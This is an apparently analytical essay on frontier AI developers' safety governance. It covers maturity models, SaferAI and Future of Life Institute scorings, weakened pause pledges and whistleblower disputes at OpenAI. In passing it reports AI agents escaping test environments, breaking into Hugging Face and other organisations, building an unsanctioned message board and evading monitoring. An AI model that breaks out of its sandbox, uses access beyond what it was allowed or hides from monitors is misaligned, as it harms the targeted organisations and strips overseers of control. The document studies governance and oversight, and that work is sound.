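
Nuclear plants rarely have serious accidents, so their inspectors look for smaller failures that could lead to one. Frontier developers could similarly count how often models escape from test environments or evade monitoring. California's SB 53 already requires reports of critical safety incidents. But a developer may be the only one who knows that a model left its test environment, whereas a bank's losses show up in its share price whether or not the bank admits to a mistake. Even the developer might not notice if someone used a biology model to plan an attack.

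Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model. No US regulator has a power over AI comparable to the NRC's power to shut a nuclear plant, although California may adopt emergency shutdown orders. A regulator would also need its own technical staff and access to the developer's records, or it could come to depend on the developer as the FAA depended on Boeing.

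The lack of shared liability is probably the hardest gap to fill. If an xAI model caused a disaster, Google wouldn't owe the victims anything and might gain customers. Nuclear utilities were mostly regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could admit weaknesses to one another without losing business. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and antitrust law makes some kinds of cooperation risky. AI insurance is also too new for insurers to make membership of a safety body a condition of doing business.

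INPO's secrecy would be a poor model for AI audits, because audits under the White House accord lack two safeguards that the nuclear industry has. INPO's members have their own money at stake when they read a bad review, and the NRC inspects the plants separately.

The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be the closest thing to INPO for frontier AI. It could send experienced engineers from one developer to review another's testing, if the companies could agree on how to protect their secrets. But it would lack the threat of lost insurance that helps keep nuclear plants in INPO.

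## How mature is safety governance, and does it improve with time?

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations scores every US nuclear plant after experienced operators visit it. Nobody does this for frontier developers, so anyone who wants to compare their safety governance has to rely mostly on what the companies publish.

Maturity is the extent to which a company defines its safety governance, carries it out, has others check it and corrects it, instead of improvising. A mature company isn't necessarily a safe one, since it may have excellent procedures and still be training a model that nobody knows how to control. A start-up can improvise everything and hurt nobody if its model is harmless.

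### From improvised to continually improved

Most maturity models are based on one that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed around 1990 to help the US Defense Department judge which software contractors were likely to deliver what they promised. The names of its five stages vary between versions, but the stages are easy to apply to a frontier developer.

| Stage | How the company handles the biology model | Evidence that would place it there |
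|---|---|---|
| Improvised | Whoever is available decides what to test and whether the result is good enough | No consistent record of who approved earlier launches |
| Repeatable | The team reuses what worked last time, but other teams do it differently | Dated tests and approvals for each launch, in different forms |
| Defined | The whole company follows one written procedure | A policy that names tests, thresholds and decision-makers, and records of several launches that match it |
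| Measured | The company knows how well its procedure works | Figures such as the share of approvals that staff skipped, or how often outsiders got past the filter |
| Continually improved | The company uses those figures to change the procedure | Revisions that respond to a particular finding, and later figures showing that the problem became rarer |

The stages are cumulative. A developer that counts safety alerts but has no agreed way of responding to them hasn't reached the measured stage, because its figures come from a different process each time.

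A company can be at different stages in different activities. OpenAI and Anthropic both have written procedures and named roles for release decisions, which puts them fairly close to the defined stage. However, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it had not specified the safeguards its policy promised for such a model. OpenAI's management of its own tests looks less mature. Before the Hugging Face breach, staff twice continued the test despite warning signs, and no public document shows that they had a rule for when to stop.

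One maturity model designed for AI builds on the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework divides the work into four functions, govern (assign responsibility), map (identify the risks), measure (test for them) and manage (act on the results), but doesn't include grades. In 2024 Ravit Dotan and colleagues turned it into a questionnaire that an evaluator can score from one to five. The evaluator considers how much of the company's work an activity covers, how robustly staff carry it out, and how many different kinds of people contribute to it. A developer would lose marks for coverage if it tested thoroughly for biological risks but ignored cyberattacks, and for diversity of input if it never asked a biologist from outside the company.

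One weakness of maturity models is that a developer could reach the defined stage by running the same inadequate biology test before every launch and filing every result. The measured stage is harder to fake, as long as the developer measures whether its safeguards work and not just whether staff completed the forms.

### The safety-culture ladder

The sociologist Ron Westrum classified organisations by how they treat bad news. Managers in a "pathological" organisation punish whoever brings it, those in a "bureaucratic" one file it, and those in a "generative" one look for it. Patrick Hudson and other psychologists working with the oil industry later extended this into five levels: pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative.

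Suppose a tester finds that simple rewordings get past the biology model's filter. At a pathological company, her manager tells her to leave this out of the report. A reactive company fixes the filter after someone has abused it. A calculative company records the finding, confirms that the required tests took place and launches on schedule. A proactive company delays the launch to look for similar weaknesses. A generative company also delays the launch, and nobody there is surprised, because senior managers expect bad news and any tester can ask for a halt.

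The calculative rung is the middle of the ladder, so a company can have extensive safety paperwork and still be far from the top. Policies are therefore poor evidence of culture. Better evidence would be what happened to the last few people who objected to a launch, and whether staff report near misses voluntarily. A rise in reports can be a good sign, since people may have become less afraid to make them.

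There is little public evidence, and it is probably biased towards bad news, because newspapers rarely report objections that managers accept. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade developers twice a year, found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. The reviewers were most critical of Meta, which had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. These findings suggest that at least some parts of these companies are on a low rung of the maturity ladder, but placing a whole company on it would require confidential surveys and interviews.

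### Twelve safety policies, 65 criteria

The most detailed comparison of written policies comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

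- identifying risks
- deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it
- reducing risks
- governance, meaning who decides, who challenges the decision and who checks.

A policy could score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion. It got 0 if it didn't mention the practice, 25 if it partly addressed it with little detail, 75 if it addressed it well, and 100 if its treatment was exemplary. The scorers gave less credit for "may" than for "will". One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency.

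Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8. The median was 18.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a developer would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had written on each criterion. The gap was even wider in governance, where the combined best provisions scored 75 per cent and the median was 20. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers may not yet know how to measure AI risk well, but could simply adopt risk committees and internal auditors, which have existed in other industries for decades. This seems right, and it makes the field's youth a poor excuse for weak governance in particular.

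Still, the 54 per cent target makes the industry look slightly better than it is, because for 16 of the 65 criteria the best provision came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the frontier leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company can easily make strict promises when its models aren't yet dangerous enough to trigger them. G42, an Emirati company, came third overall and second in governance, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's policy.

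Most scores for board oversight were very low. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each got 90 per cent because their policies give the board explicit authority over safety decisions. Anthropic got 25 per cent, and the other nine developers got 10 or less. Scores for internal audit were lower overall. Microsoft got the highest, at 50 per cent, G42 and Anthropic got 25, and seven developers, including OpenAI and Meta, got zero. Developers were somewhat more willing to promise external audits. G42 got 90 per cent for promising one every year, and Anthropic got 75 for a roughly annual review, although that review covers only whether the company followed its procedures.

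A zero means only that the policy doesn't mention a practice. Meta has an internal audit department, yet its safety policy scored zero for internal audit. The omission still matters because the policy gives the department no role in checking whether Meta follows it.

### How Anthropic got 34 per cent

Anthropic scored 26 per cent for identifying risks, 21 for analysing them, 41 for reducing them and 49 for governance. The overall score is the average of the four:

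(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 ≈ 34

The governance figure comes from 20 marks. Anthropic got 90 for letting staff report breaches anonymously and protecting them from retaliation. It got 75 each for having a Responsible Scaling Officer and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It got 25 each for board oversight and internal audit, and 0 for a management risk committee and a central risk team, because its policy described neither. The unweighted average is about 51, but SaferAI gave more weight to the practices it considers more important, which lowered the result to 49.

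The scores are more precise than the judgements behind them. SaferAI gave Anthropic 75 for its Responsible Scaling Officer while admitting that it couldn't tell whether the officer makes decisions or challenges them, and a chief risk officer who does both is a much weaker check. It also couldn't account for Anthropic having given the job to a co-founder who runs its research. On the other hand, Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, and the company could probably raise its score for board oversight by describing that committee in its policy, without changing anything it does.

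### Why the rankings differ

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses much more than policies. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety research, harm that products have already caused, lobbying and military work. Seven experts graded the companies in the areas they knew, on a scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3), and the institute averaged their grades.

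| Developer | SaferAI's overall score for the policy, December 2025 | SaferAI's score for governance | Institute's overall grade, July 2026 | Institute's grade for governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ (2.66) | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C (2.28) | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C (2.01) | C- |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F (0.65) | F |
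| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | Not graded | Not graded |
| DeepSeek | No policy | No policy | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | No policy | No policy | F (0.33) | F |

SaferAI scores Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but the institute's reviewers rate Google DeepMind well above Meta. SaferAI gave Meta marks for describing concrete ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and took marks off Google DeepMind for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The institute also gave Google DeepMind credit for its research and for watermarking AI-generated material, neither of which a review of policies would count. AI Lab Watch, a website that also counted a wide range of practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

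Reviewers' values affect the institute's grades more than SaferAI's scores, because each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator in an area. Two indicators also partly measure a company's relationship with the institute. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A developer could have a strong board and careful tests and still oppose that ban.

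The two assessments aren't fully independent either. The institute uses SaferAI's list of indicators to judge safety policies and draws on SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers do the grading. Both rank Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies highest, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two investigations were separate.

A company's score can depend more on the choice of standard than on anything the company does. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge scored developers against 42 practices that the UK government had listed in 2023, and the best company reached 82 per cent. SaferAI set a much harder standard, based on what a nuclear plant or an airline would have to show. SaferAI's earlier ratings aren't comparable with its current ones, because it used to judge all of a company's published documents and now judges only the formal policy.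 Under the earlier method, it gave Anthropic 2.2 out of 5 and xAI zero in October 2024, as TIME reported.

Trends within one series are more informative, though reviewers and indicators change a little between editions. Between the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic's grade for safety policy rose from C to B-, while its grade for governance fell from A- to B. Google DeepMind improved in both areas. xAI's governance grade fell from C- to F. The leading companies' policies have become fuller, but the grades don't show governance maturing steadily across the industry.

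### Good documents, poor conduct

xAI is the clearest example of decoupling. It had committed in its safety policy to sharing the results of its tests, but in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75 per cent for its promises to protect whistleblowers. The institute's reviewers, who looked beyond the policy, found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

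OpenAI is a more instructive case because its documents were better. Its policy had one of the two highest marks for board oversight, and the institute judged it the leader in risk assessment on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. Less than six weeks later, its agents broke into Hugging Face. The high marks had some basis, since OpenAI tests for an unusually wide range of risks and its board committee can halt a release. However, those strengths mainly concern what OpenAI releases, and the breach happened during a test. The institute's reviewers had noticed a related weakness when OpenAI told them that outsiders had finished testing a model only after it had been broadly used inside the company for a time.

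A document can also look good because the people who write it don't have to carry it out. Lawyers and policy staff can write that the company will investigate every suspicious result, but an engineer with a deadline has to decide whether an odd log entry is suspicious. Unless somebody compares the policy with the engineer's records, the company will keep its high mark. Conversely, a careful company may get a low mark because it avoids detailed promises that California can now fine it for breaking. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits.

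### From the first policy to the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea behind safety policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. Stelling and colleagues list six signatories that had not published a policy, including Mistral and MiniMax. DeepSeek never signed.

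The Seoul commitments made safety policies normal among leading developers within about a year, a real achievement for a promise with no penalty for breaking it. But the commitments let each company set and change its own limits, and several soon changed theirs.

### Have the companies learned or retreated?

The institute's reviewers concluded in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. The companies could reply that they wrote their first policies before anyone had tried to follow one, and that never changing a policy would be a sign of immaturity. Both accounts fit some of the changes. A company that has learned something should be able to say what experience showed that the old rule was wrong, and outsiders should be able to check the new rule about as easily as the old one.

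**xAI's thresholds and outside tests.** In its draft policy of February 2025, xAI set specific capability thresholds and committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills. In its final policy, published in August, xAI dropped the thresholds and the commitment to outside tests. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may" do so. The final policy did set numerical limits on how a model behaves, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, but these don't show how dangerous the model would be if someone got past its safeguards. The draft thresholds might have been too low, but xAI didn't explain why it dropped them. This was a retreat, although the record doesn't show whether competition or convenience caused it.

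In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its policy to cover models that manipulate people and models that might resist human control. Both additions were justified, as evidence about these risks had grown. But the same revision removed some useful detail. The threshold for models that speed up AI research had been, for example, doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, and it became "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which people could interpret very differently. Google DeepMind also stopped naming the councils that review dangerous results, including its AGI Safety Council, and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". A company may learn from experience that a number is a poor measure, but it is hard to see what it could learn that would justify not telling outsiders which body makes a decision.

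When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The argument for the clause is that holding back a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. The public announcement also makes an adjustment easier to monitor than a quiet change of standards would be. But OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions are met, and the clause lets it loosen its requirements in response to a competitor's release rather than new findings about its own model.

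OpenAI made a less noticed change in the same revision. Its trial version had included a dedicated effort to find kinds of risk not yet on the list, but Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the new version. None of the twelve developers scored more than 10 per cent on this criterion, so OpenAI had given up a practice in which it was ahead of every other developer.

**Anthropic's pledge to pause.** Anthropic's February 24, 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has attracted the most criticism. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't provide them. Under the new policy, Anthropic need not pause if it has no significant lead over its competitors.

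The old pledge was less absolute than many people remember. Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent ones, though it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. If the full safeguards weren't ready for a model it was about to release, it promised only to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels."

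*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence of the rewritten policy on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if others didn't make similar ones. It says people nonetheless came to believe that the company was making a binding commitment. It also argues that if Anthropic was never going to stop while its rivals continued, it was more honest to say so in advance. Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

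The defender is probably right that the new text is a better guide to what Anthropic would do. Anthropic also explained its reasons at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for their deletions. But Anthropic seems to have learned mainly that its rivals wouldn't make the same promise. It both learned from experience and retreated under competition, and explaining itself well did not help the people who had counted on the pledge.

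**Anthropic's reports and outside reviewers.** The same rewrite added obligations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work, and sets rules for how it selects outside reviewers and what access they get. These additions look like learning, because the old policy concentrated on whether a model had crossed a line, and Anthropic had found such lines hard to draw. A report that sets out the whole argument for why a model's risk is acceptable gives a reviewer much more to criticise. The first policy didn't provide for checks like SecureBio's current review of the biological chapter in Anthropic's August report. However, an unfavourable review doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop, whereas the old pledge did, at least on paper.

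### How the clauses about rivals interact

Each clause about competitors is defensible by itself, but together they could lower standards across the industry without any company deciding to lower them. Suppose a careless developer releases a biology model that helps novices as much as the hypothetical one does. Four other companies could then release dangerous models of their own while following their policies exactly. OpenAI may adjust its requirements. Google DeepMind can treat its own model as adding little risk, because its 2025 policy lets it compare itself with competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which Meta's model no longer would. Anthropic doesn't have to pause, because it lacks a clear lead.

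The original promises were supposed to prevent this, because a company that had to stop regardless of its rivals would have had a strong reason to push for rules that stopped everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI now say they support the option of a coordinated slowdown, but the Future of Life Institute points out that neither has promised to go first or defined what would trigger one.

Under California's SB 53, a developer can still weaken its safety policy, but it has to do so openly. xAI's unexplained deletions of August 2025 would now expose it to a penalty. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) is therefore a little too pessimistic about the law when it describes voluntary safety as eroding before governments have put anything durable in its place.

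### Revisions since the summer of 2026

So far, the best-documented changes OpenAI and Anthropic have made in response to the breaches of 2026 are to their practices, such as pausing training, isolating tests better and admitting outside evaluators. They have been slower to update their policies. OpenAI, for example, hadn't revised its Preparedness Framework by September.

Anthropic revises its policy much more often. It published four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and later went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in less than five months. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, three weeks before Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, so public discussion of those breaches can't have influenced it. Frequent revision can be a sign of learning, but it also makes an auditor's work harder, because decisions made in March and June may have to be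 judged against different texts.

A revision that drew on the summer's experience would probably specify when staff must stop a test, such as when agents communicate through a channel nobody gave them or when a server crashes for reasons nobody understands. It would also specify who can restart the test and how soon the board has to hear about it. The company could then measure how often staff followed the rule and how quickly they acted. If it published those figures and they improved over a year or two, they would be much stronger evidence of maturity than a higher score for its policy.

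## Do companies practise safety because they must or because they value it?

Two developers could adopt the same rule for stopping a dangerous test, one because an auditor demanded it and the other because the Hugging Face breach frightened its engineers. They would look identical on paper, but they would probably behave differently the first time a test went wrong in a way the rule didn't cover.

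Safety practice is compliance-driven when a company does only as much as rules or auditors require. It is value-oriented when the company's members do the work because they believe it is right, even where no rule requires it. Most companies mix the two, so it is more useful to ask how much of their safety work would continue if nobody required it.

### Compliance and integrity strategies

Lynn Sharp Paine of Harvard Business School drew this distinction in *Managing for Organizational Integrity* (1994). Since 1991, US sentencing guidelines had allowed lower fines for convicted companies that had a programme to prevent crime, and many companies responded with codes of conduct designed largely by lawyers. Paine called this a compliance strategy, which aims to prevent lawbreaking through training, audits, penalties and limits on what employees can decide for themselves.

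An integrity strategy also includes the law, audits and penalties, but it makes managers responsible for ethical behaviour and builds the company's values into ordinary decisions, such as setting targets. One of Paine's examples was the retailer Sears, whose car repair shops were accused of selling customers unnecessary work. Sears had given the staff sales quotas and commissions, and a stricter rule against selling unnecessary work would have left those incentives in place. A frontier developer would make the same mistake if it banned skipping safety tests but promised customers a launch date that left no time for the tests.

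In an interview with strategy+business, Paine described questions that managers should ask about any decision, including whether it respects the legitimate claims of the people it affects. The hypothetical biology model could pass every test in its developer's policy and still raise a problem on this question, because the people a pathogen would kill never agreed to the risk.

### What employees told researchers

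In *Managing ethics and legal compliance*, Treviño and colleagues (1999) surveyed employees at six large American companies. They compared employees' views of their company's ethics programme with outcomes such as misconduct, awareness of ethical issues and willingness to give managers bad news.

Programmes based on shared values were associated with less misconduct and better results overall. It helped when leaders were committed to ethics, treated employees fairly, rewarded ethical conduct and followed their own policies consistently. According to Treviño and colleagues, the most harmful features were a culture of unquestioning obedience and a belief among employees that the programme existed only to protect top management from blame.

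Compliance programmes had some benefit too. In a separate survey at one large financial company, *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs* (Weaver and Treviño, 1999) linked a values orientation to seven outcomes and a compliance orientation to four.

Both surveys depend on what employees chose to report. Someone who likes the company may praise its ethics programme and also overlook misconduct, which would link favourable views of the programme to less reported misconduct even if the programme did nothing. People who care about ethics may also notice more wrongdoing, which could weaken that link. A survey taken at one time can't establish whether a values programme improves behaviour or whether well-behaved employees see their programme more favourably.

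The findings may also apply less well to frontier AI. Most employees know fraud is wrong, but an engineer who restarts a risky test may believe it is safe.

Experiments can better separate cause from effect, though they usually involve low stakes. *Modeling the Message* (Killingsworth, 2012) describes one in which business students played managers and received a memo from their chief executive. One version praised a culture of doing "what it takes to be competitive", and the other a culture of doing what is right. Students who read the competitive memo and strongly believed that business is inherently moral were 33 times as likely as the average participant to inflate a later insurance claim, even though the memo hadn't mentioned insurance.

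Killingsworth also explains how a penalty can weaken a sense of obligation. When several day care centres began charging parents a small fine for collecting their children late, lateness nearly doubled, apparently because parents now saw it as something they could pay for. A maximum fine of $1 million could have a similar effect on a developer worth a trillion dollars. Killingsworth also relies on weaker evidence, an experiment in which students stopped cheating after they tried to recall the Ten Commandments. Other laboratories repeated it in 2018 and found no such effect.

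### Policies that are mostly for show

Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied decoupling, in which an organisation adopts the offices and procedures that outsiders expect while its staff carry on much as before.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley, studied how US employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but didn't specify how employers should comply. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Judges gradually accepted these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this symbolic compliance. Employers helped shape the law that was supposed to control them by deciding what compliance looked like.

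The same could happen to frontier safety policies. Developers invented them in 2023, and California later made them compulsory for the largest companies. Suppose victims of the biology model sue its developer, which shows the court that it had a published policy, a board committee and a completed test for every launch. A judge who can't assess the test may accept all this as reasonable care. Other developers would then have a strong reason to copy the paperwork and little reason to find out whether the test was any good.

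Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often can't inspect the work itself, so they inspect the system that is supposed to control it. Organisations then produce whatever auditors can check. Their records may stop reflecting the work, or the work may change to suit the audit.

xAI's limit on how often its models answer restricted queries is a good example of something easy to audit, since anyone with the list of queries can count the answers. A testing team that knows auditors will check this number may concentrate on the listed queries. It would have less time to let a biologist spend a month looking for unexpected ways past the filter, which might produce no figure at all. The audit would be accurate even though the testing had got worse.

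Ethical Systems' *Compliance & Ethics Programs* leaves open whether too much attention to compliance crowds out ethics and gives an organisation a false sense of its own goodness, but it concludes that compliance and ethics programmes are at least somewhat successful on average. Even a policy that management adopted for show can help employees, because a tester who objects to a launch can point out that the company's own rules forbid it.

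### Why rules and values need each other

Rules bind even people who don't want to follow them, and can survive a change of leader. A developer whose safety depends on its founders' convictions could change completely after a takeover, a death or a bad year. Strong convictions can also mislead a well-meaning chief executive into releasing a risky model to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

Values matter most in situations that no rule covers. OpenAI's release policy had no instructions for what staff should do when agents built themselves a message board during a test. An employee who cared only about compliance could have found nothing in the policy and continued, while one who cared about safety might have stopped the test anyway.

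Neither legal requirements nor a company's own values work well alone. The anonymous reporting channel that California's SB 53 requires is useless unless somebody is worried enough to use it. Good intentions are hard to sustain when competitors are less scrupulous, as Anthropic's weakened promise to pause suggests. A rule that binds everyone lets a conscientious company act on its values without losing customers to less careful competitors.

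### Four tests of what a company values

Outsiders can't observe values, but they can look for conduct that rules alone wouldn't explain.

| Test | Sign that the company values safety | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Costs borne without obligation | It gives up revenue that it could lawfully have earned | It expects to gain a better reputation, or the product wasn't ready |
| Conduct where nobody checks | Staff run private tests as carefully as public ones | They fear a leak or a later investigation |
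| Treatment of people who bring bad news | Critics get answers and keep their influence | Management tolerates criticism that it can ignore |
| Pay and promotion | Someone who delays a launch for good reason does as well as someone who ships on time | Safety is in the written criteria, but revenue decides |

OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken costly steps that no law required. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. OpenAI acted when its agents' break-ins were already a national scandal, so fear for its reputation could explain the decision. That explanation is a little weaker for Anthropic, which acted before the summer's breaches became public, although a company that markets itself on safety gains something by looking careful.

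The evidence on how companies behave when nobody checks is worse for OpenAI. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to Sam Altman on October 29. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time.

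This account reached the public third-hand, and executives who hear many warnings will inevitably reject some that turn out to be right. But if the account is accurate, the launch schedule determined how carefully OpenAI ran a test that outsiders weren't supposed to see. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI announced that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. That is encouraging, although it is easier to build a monitor that catches an attack after studying it.

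### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI lost much of its safety leadership in 2024. After Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left in May, the company disbanded the Superalignment team they had led, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic in August, and Lilian Weng, another safety leader, left in November.

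The Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, also lost its first two heads. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI moved the first, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in the spring of 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI said it had put the Safety Advisory Group in charge of all safety governance and divided the preparedness work among several teams. That could be a sensible way to make safety part of ordinary work, but it could also leave nobody senior enough to insist on it.

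Leike blamed OpenAI's priorities when he left. Schulman said that he wasn't leaving over a lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders were keen to invest in it, as Сизов reported. Both went to the same competitor, so neither was disinterested, and people who leave an employer often have reasons to be polite. The departures are good evidence that several experts preferred to work elsewhere, but weaker evidence that OpenAI punished people for raising concerns.

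OpenAI's exit agreements are more troubling. Until May 2024, departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it, and Altman apologised. A company that wants to hear bad news has no good reason to threaten to take back people's shares if they won't promise to stay silent.

The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, asked developers to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from taking their concerns to anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues," as quoted in The Hill.

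### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Both had also campaigned to keep models' chains of thought readable so that developers can still monitor them.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In September, The Information published a story about a new technique in GPT-6 Astra that revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

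OpenAI maintains that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the three had described in public, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that each of them had violated policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

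The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, wrote that the company dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, adding that "talking to METR was my job", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt, who had joined the investigation, and that he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it.

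Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the researchers' claim, that OpenAI fired them for speaking out. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier post in which Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad that he was allowed to say so. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to withdraw from its work with METR, but the two signed a new agreement the following month. That agreement restricted contact between assessors and staff, so the researchers' fear had some basis.

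Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have looked harder for violations because of who they were. To find out, one would need to know how OpenAI treats people who break the same rules but have never criticised the company. It has faced this suspicion before, when it dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak of what he described as a harmless brainstorming document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

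Google had a comparable dispute in 2021, when it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, co-lead of its ethical AI team, for moving confidential files out of the company. She had been looking for evidence about how Google had treated her colleague Timnit Gebru, whose departure followed an argument over a paper on the risks of language models. When critics work with confidential information, a company can nearly always, and sometimes correctly, describe the problem as a breach of confidentiality.

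Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the dismissals may have made its staff less willing to speak. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. The Christian Science Monitor's *Workers to firms* reports that Treviño studied four large companies and found that employees who thought decisions were unbiased were much more likely to say they would report violations. OpenAI had legitimate reasons not to publish the evidence, but it could have explained its decision to the researchers in writing and asked its Safety and Security Committee, to which they had appealed, to review the case. OpenAI didn't say in its public statement whether the committee had done so.

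### Whistleblowing policies, pay and promotion

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the controversy over its exit agreements. The following summer, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company it graded that had published its full whistleblowing policy, but OpenAI's record has since become one of the most disputed in the industry.

Such policies usually protect reports to managers, directors or the authorities. SB 53 has similar limits, so it wouldn't clearly have protected a conversation with an outside researcher like Greenblatt. Developers need to tell staff exactly what they may discuss with assessors. Anthropic has started to do this, and its employees know they may talk to METR but not about model design. At OpenAI, Korbak is still asking for clear rules.

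Employees can also speak out by resigning. David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's Safety Systems team, resigned in September 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). That same month, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning that AI might wipe out humanity. His departure suggests that Anthropic's emphasis on safety doesn't satisfy everyone who works there.

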